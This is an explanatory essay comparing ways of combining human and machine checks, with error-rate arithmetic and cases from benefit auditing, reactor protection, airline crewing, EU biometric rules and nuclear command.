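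"Both must agree" and "either may stop" can describe the same arrangement. If two officers must both approve a missile launch, either can stop it, but if two pharmacists must both object before a prescription is held back, neither can stop it alone. To avoid this ambiguity, the calculations below count alarms, meaning verdicts that a danger is real.

### The arithmetic of a second check

Suppose a warning system raises 10 false alarms a year and misses 1% of real events. A person examines each alarm before anyone acts on it, and passes 5% of the false alarms and rejects 2% of the real events. An alarm now counts only if both accept it:

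false alarms = 10 × 5% = 0.5 a year

misses = 1% + (99% × 2%) = 2.98%

False alarms fall by 95%, but misses almost triple. The person can't recover anything the machine missed, because only its alarms reach them.

The effect is the opposite if the person watches the same signals separately and either one can raise the alarm. Suppose the person would raise 4 false alarms a year, 0.5 of them shared with the machine, and would miss 2% of real events whether or not the machine detected them:

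false alarms = 10 + 4 − 0.5 = 13.5 a year

misses = 1% × 2% = 0.02%

The 0.02% figure holds only if the person and the machine miss events independently. If the person missed half of the events that the machine missed, the figure would be 0.5%, or 25 times as high.

In the fourth arrangement, the person sees only the signals that the machine is unsure about. Suppose that these include 8 of its 10 false alarms, 20 harmless signals that it would have narrowly dismissed, and 5% of real events, among them half of those it would have missed. If the person judges them as accurately as before, then:

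false alarms = 2 + (28 × 5%) = 3.4 a year

misses = 0.5% + (5% × 2%) = 0.6%

| Arrangement | False alarms a year | Real events missed |
|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 10 | 1% |
| Both must accept the alarm | 0.5 | 2.98% |
| Either can raise the alarm | 13.5 | 0.02% |
| Person judges the uncertain cases | 3.4 | 0.6% |

The last arrangement reduces both errors compared with the machine alone, but only because the invented machine's confidence is a fairly good indicator of when it might be wrong. If the machine made most of its mistakes with full confidence, the person would never see those mistakes.

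### Which error costs more

To choose between the arrangements, one can express all costs in false alarms:

yearly cost = false alarms + x × share of real events missed

x is the number of real events a year multiplied by the harm from missing one, counting the harm from a false alarm as 1. With the figures in the table, requiring both the machine and the person to accept the alarm does the least total harm when x is below about 120. Sending uncertain cases to a person is best between 120 and about 1,740, and letting either raise the alarm is best above that.

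The rarity of an event matters as much as its severity. Suppose a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms. If a real event happens once in ten years, x is 50, and the person and the machine should both have to agree before an alarm is raised. If it happens once a year, x is 500, and the person should judge the uncertain cases. If it happens ten times a year, x is 5,000, and either should be able to raise the alarm.

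Using the machine alone is never the cheapest option in this example. But the formula leaves out the person's wages, and saving those wages is often the reason for proposing it.

### Time and safe defaults

A confirming step helps only if it finishes in time. Suppose the person answers too late for 10% of real events. If silence counts as rejection, the miss rate rises from 2.98% to 12.7%. If silence counts as acceptance, the machine decides those cases alone. Someone has to choose between these rules in advance, as with missile warnings, where waiting for radar used up about half the available time.

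A safe default is an action that does little harm if the alarm is false, such as holding a prescription until the pharmacist has phoned the doctor. When there is a safe default, either the person or the machine should usually be able to trigger it. A machine that can only stop things works best in this situation. Its match rate hardly matters, because the person still catches errors on their own and the machine can only add to what they catch. The benefit shrinks if the person checks less carefully because the machine is there, or if the machine stops so many cases that staff start overriding it.

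Some decisions have no safe default, and others lose theirs partway through. An aircraft can abandon a take-off at low speed but can't stop in the air. In such cases, a machine that can stop things can also cause an accident, as MCAS did when it acted on one faulty sensor.

### Choosing which cases a person sees

Sending disputed cases to a person, as breast screening programmes do, requires two reviews of every case. It also misses cases where both reviewers make the same error.

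Sending a human reviewer only the cases in which the machine reports low confidence takes less work than sending every case, but it helps only if the machine is less confident when it is wrong. Ahuja measured this with a score that is 1 if confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones and 0.5 if it carries no information. AI tools summarising real investment fund documents scored 0.52 on average. A reviewer who checked their least confident statements would have found errors barely faster than by picking statements at random.

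A confidence cut-off chosen on old cases can also fail on new ones. In Ahuja's test, the cut-off kept the remaining errors below 1% for 17 of 20 tools that cited sources and stated their confidence. When the tools also rechecked their own answers, it did so for 16 of 20, and the tools took nearly twice as long.

Adding two rules that don't depend on the machine's confidence is safer. One sends certain kinds of cases, such as changes to a production database, to a person every time. The other sends a person a random sample of the cases where the machine's confidence was high, to find confident mistakes before they do harm.

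### Errors that leave no trace in the file

A machine may also assign high confidence to a case because the evidence against it is missing. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this problem in SNAP, the American food-benefit programme. Mistakes cost money and can leave a family short of food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the programme's cost, so many of them want to check cases before paying.

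The simulation compared three arrangements:

- **AI-based review:** a language model compares the documents with what the caseworker entered and flags discrepancies. A person checks each flag.
- **Risk-based review:** a statistical model ranks cases by how likely they are to contain an error. People then search the riskiest cases without being told where to look.
- **Combined review:** people check the AI's flags first and then search the cases that have none.

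Twenty-seven jurisdictions (26 states and the District of Columbia) started at or above the limit. AI-based review brought 19 of them below it, risk-based review brought 25, and combined review brought 26. In jurisdictions where both risk-based and combined review succeeded, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much.

Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that people would correct 80% of those, or 64% of all visible errors. But the AI would find none of the errors that leave no trace in the file, such as wages from a job the applicant never mentioned. An ordinary search took twice as long per check and succeeded only half the time, but it worked on both kinds of error.

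Making the AI more accurate hardly helped. AI-based review succeeded in 21 of the 27 jurisdictions, up from 19, when the AI flagged every visible error. It succeeded in all 27 when the AI also had the information needed to detect unreported income.

The District of Columbia stayed above the limit under combined review, partly because reviewers checked only the AI's flags in a flagged case and didn't search the rest of it. When the simulation let them search the rest of those cases, all 27 met the limit, though usually at a higher cost. Reviewers should therefore keep searching a case after checking what the machine flagged.

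These results depend on assumptions, because no AI read a real case file. The most doubtful assumption, which favours people, is that a reviewer given ten minutes has a 50% chance of correcting the error when an applicant hasn't reported a job. The reviewer reads the same file as the AI, so they can't see the job either. They would probably have to phone the applicant or consult wage records, which a program could also consult.

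### Reactors: an operator may be the backup

A nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down or starts emergency cooling when a measurement crosses a limit. Such systems have several redundant channels, but digital channels may all run the same software, so one hidden fault could disable them all at once. In *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells its staff how to judge a plant's defences against this.

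If such a failure would add significantly to the plant's risk and other measures don't deal with it, the plant must have a backup that is unlikely to fail from the same cause. The backup can be automatic, or it can be an operator, if four conditions hold:

1. The operator can act soon enough to limit the accident.
2. A human-factors evaluation has shown that the action is feasible and reliable.
3. The displays and controls are unlikely to share the fault. A manual switch should connect downstream of the equipment that the fault could disable.
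4. The operator can reach the equipment during the accident, and it works in those conditions.

If no operator can meet these conditions and no existing system can do the job, the plant needs a new automatic backup. Even then, the control room must normally have independent displays and controls for the most important safety functions, such as stopping the nuclear reaction and cooling the core.

The NRC therefore lets either the machine or the person start protection, which makes sense because shutting down is usually the safe default. But starting equipment unnecessarily isn't always safe. The guidance warns that if emergency cooling starts only partly and the display shows a full start, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if nothing had started.

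A plant can also avoid needing a backup by testing the digital system with every possible combination and sequence of inputs. A very simple device could pass such a test, but no language model could.

The most serious objection concerns a 2023 Commission change that lets plants argue that a shared software failure isn't a significant risk and leave out the backup. But the guidance itself says that traditional analysis can't predict how likely these failures are, and that some risk models leave out the details of digital equipment, so a plant could end up relying on a probability that nobody knows. The NRC partly addresses this by requiring its staff to check safety margins as well as the calculated risk.

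Others have objected to technical details. An earlier draft gave the main system priority over a new backup wherever the two shared equipment. A comment published by the NRC pointed out that a hidden fault in the main system could then stop the backup from working. The 2024 version instead gives safety commands priority over other functions. A commenter in a separate NRC file complained that France was on its fourth generation of digital controls while the United States had not reached its first.

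### Cockpits: two pilots for now

European rules require two pilots on large airliners. Manufacturers want to let one fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which EASA treats separately from having only one pilot for the whole flight. Dutch and German research centres studied the cruise proposal for EASA. Rutten, Zon and Roelen concluded in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) that nobody can currently show it would be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls.

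One reason is that pilots monitor each other. In a simulation study cited in the report, pilots took about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was incapacitated. A colleague can see sweating or a change in skin colour, and can ask a question. Sensors that track the eyes or heart are less reliable. Software that looks for illogical commands has few to check during a cruise, when a healthy pilot may give no commands for a long time.

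Pilots also check each other's decisions. Software could do this for some predictable tasks, but the researchers found nothing that could do it for the rest. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake after the other pilot returned.

The sleeping pilot isn't an immediate backup either, because grogginess can last up to 35 minutes after waking. The aircraft can't stop and wait, so the pilot may be too late to confirm a decision.

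AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends flying large airliners with a single pilot. Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) had reported in January that EASA had postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030.

The best argument against the agency's caution is that failing to show one pilot is as safe as two doesn't prove that one pilot is less safe. The manufacturers had not shared details of their new systems, so the researchers could not assess them. The simulator experiments were also small, and in one, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had been resting. European rules already let a pilot take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes while the other flies alone.

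IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, replies that automation can't make up for a missing pilot. Its members have jobs at stake, but the proposal goes well beyond current practice, since it would leave one pilot alone for two to two and a half hours, about three times as long as during a controlled rest. The manufacturers know what their systems can do, so it is reasonable to expect them to supply the missing evidence.

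### Biometric identification: two people must confirm

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the European Union's AI Act bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face that software picks out in a crowd, until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Those people must be competent and trained, and have the necessary authority.

This is the "both must agree" arrangement with a second person added, so it reduces false matches and increases missed matches. The untrained volunteers studied by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 21% of the hardest false matches and rejected about a third of the true matches. If two such people judged independently, both would accept only 4% of those false matches, but at least one would reject 56% of the true matches. Trained staff should make fewer errors of both kinds. The 4% is too low, because a close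 lookalike who fools one person is likely to fool another.

That trade-off makes sense if a match can lead to an arrest, but less so if the aim is to find a missing child. The rule is also weaker in practice if the two checks aren't independent. The law's introductory text, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator, who may already have seen its result.

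The rule was due to start in August 2026 but does not apply yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements will cover systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies them, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

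The rule's greatest weakness is its exemption for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a person can lose their freedom because of a false match. In these areas, European or national law can waive the requirement for a second person if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

Critics also object to the Act's general approach to oversight. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people trust accurate systems more and so notice fewer of their failures. Adding a second person doesn't solve this if both trust the software. By contrast, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the delay has only postponed the problem.

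### Nuclear weapons: promises of human control

No regulator can enforce human control of nuclear weapons, so there are only government commitments. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congress added in a December 2024 defence law that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action.

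Britain's Ministry of Defence promised in its 2022 policy on military AI to maintain human political control of British nuclear weapons at all times. In November 2024, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments' accounts of the meeting record this.

The American posture review goes further than what Xi and Biden affirmed because it also covers the information a president uses to decide. Under the Xi-Biden wording, a machine could detect an attack, judge it to be real and recommend a response, leaving a leader a few minutes to approve it. That approval would add little protection. The officers who recognised the false alarms of 1980 could look at the sensor data themselves, but none of these commitments guarantees that a leader's advisers will be able to do the same. Other countries also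 cannot verify the commitments.

Some strategists think such promises are dangerous for the opposite reason. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that faster weapons could leave an American president too little time to respond, and that the United States should consider an automated system with responses chosen in advance. But a false alarm in that system could start a nuclear war, which makes it at least as harmful as a missed attack. Missile submarines also weaken the case for speed because they are hard to find and can retaliate after an attack, so a president who doubts a warning can wait.
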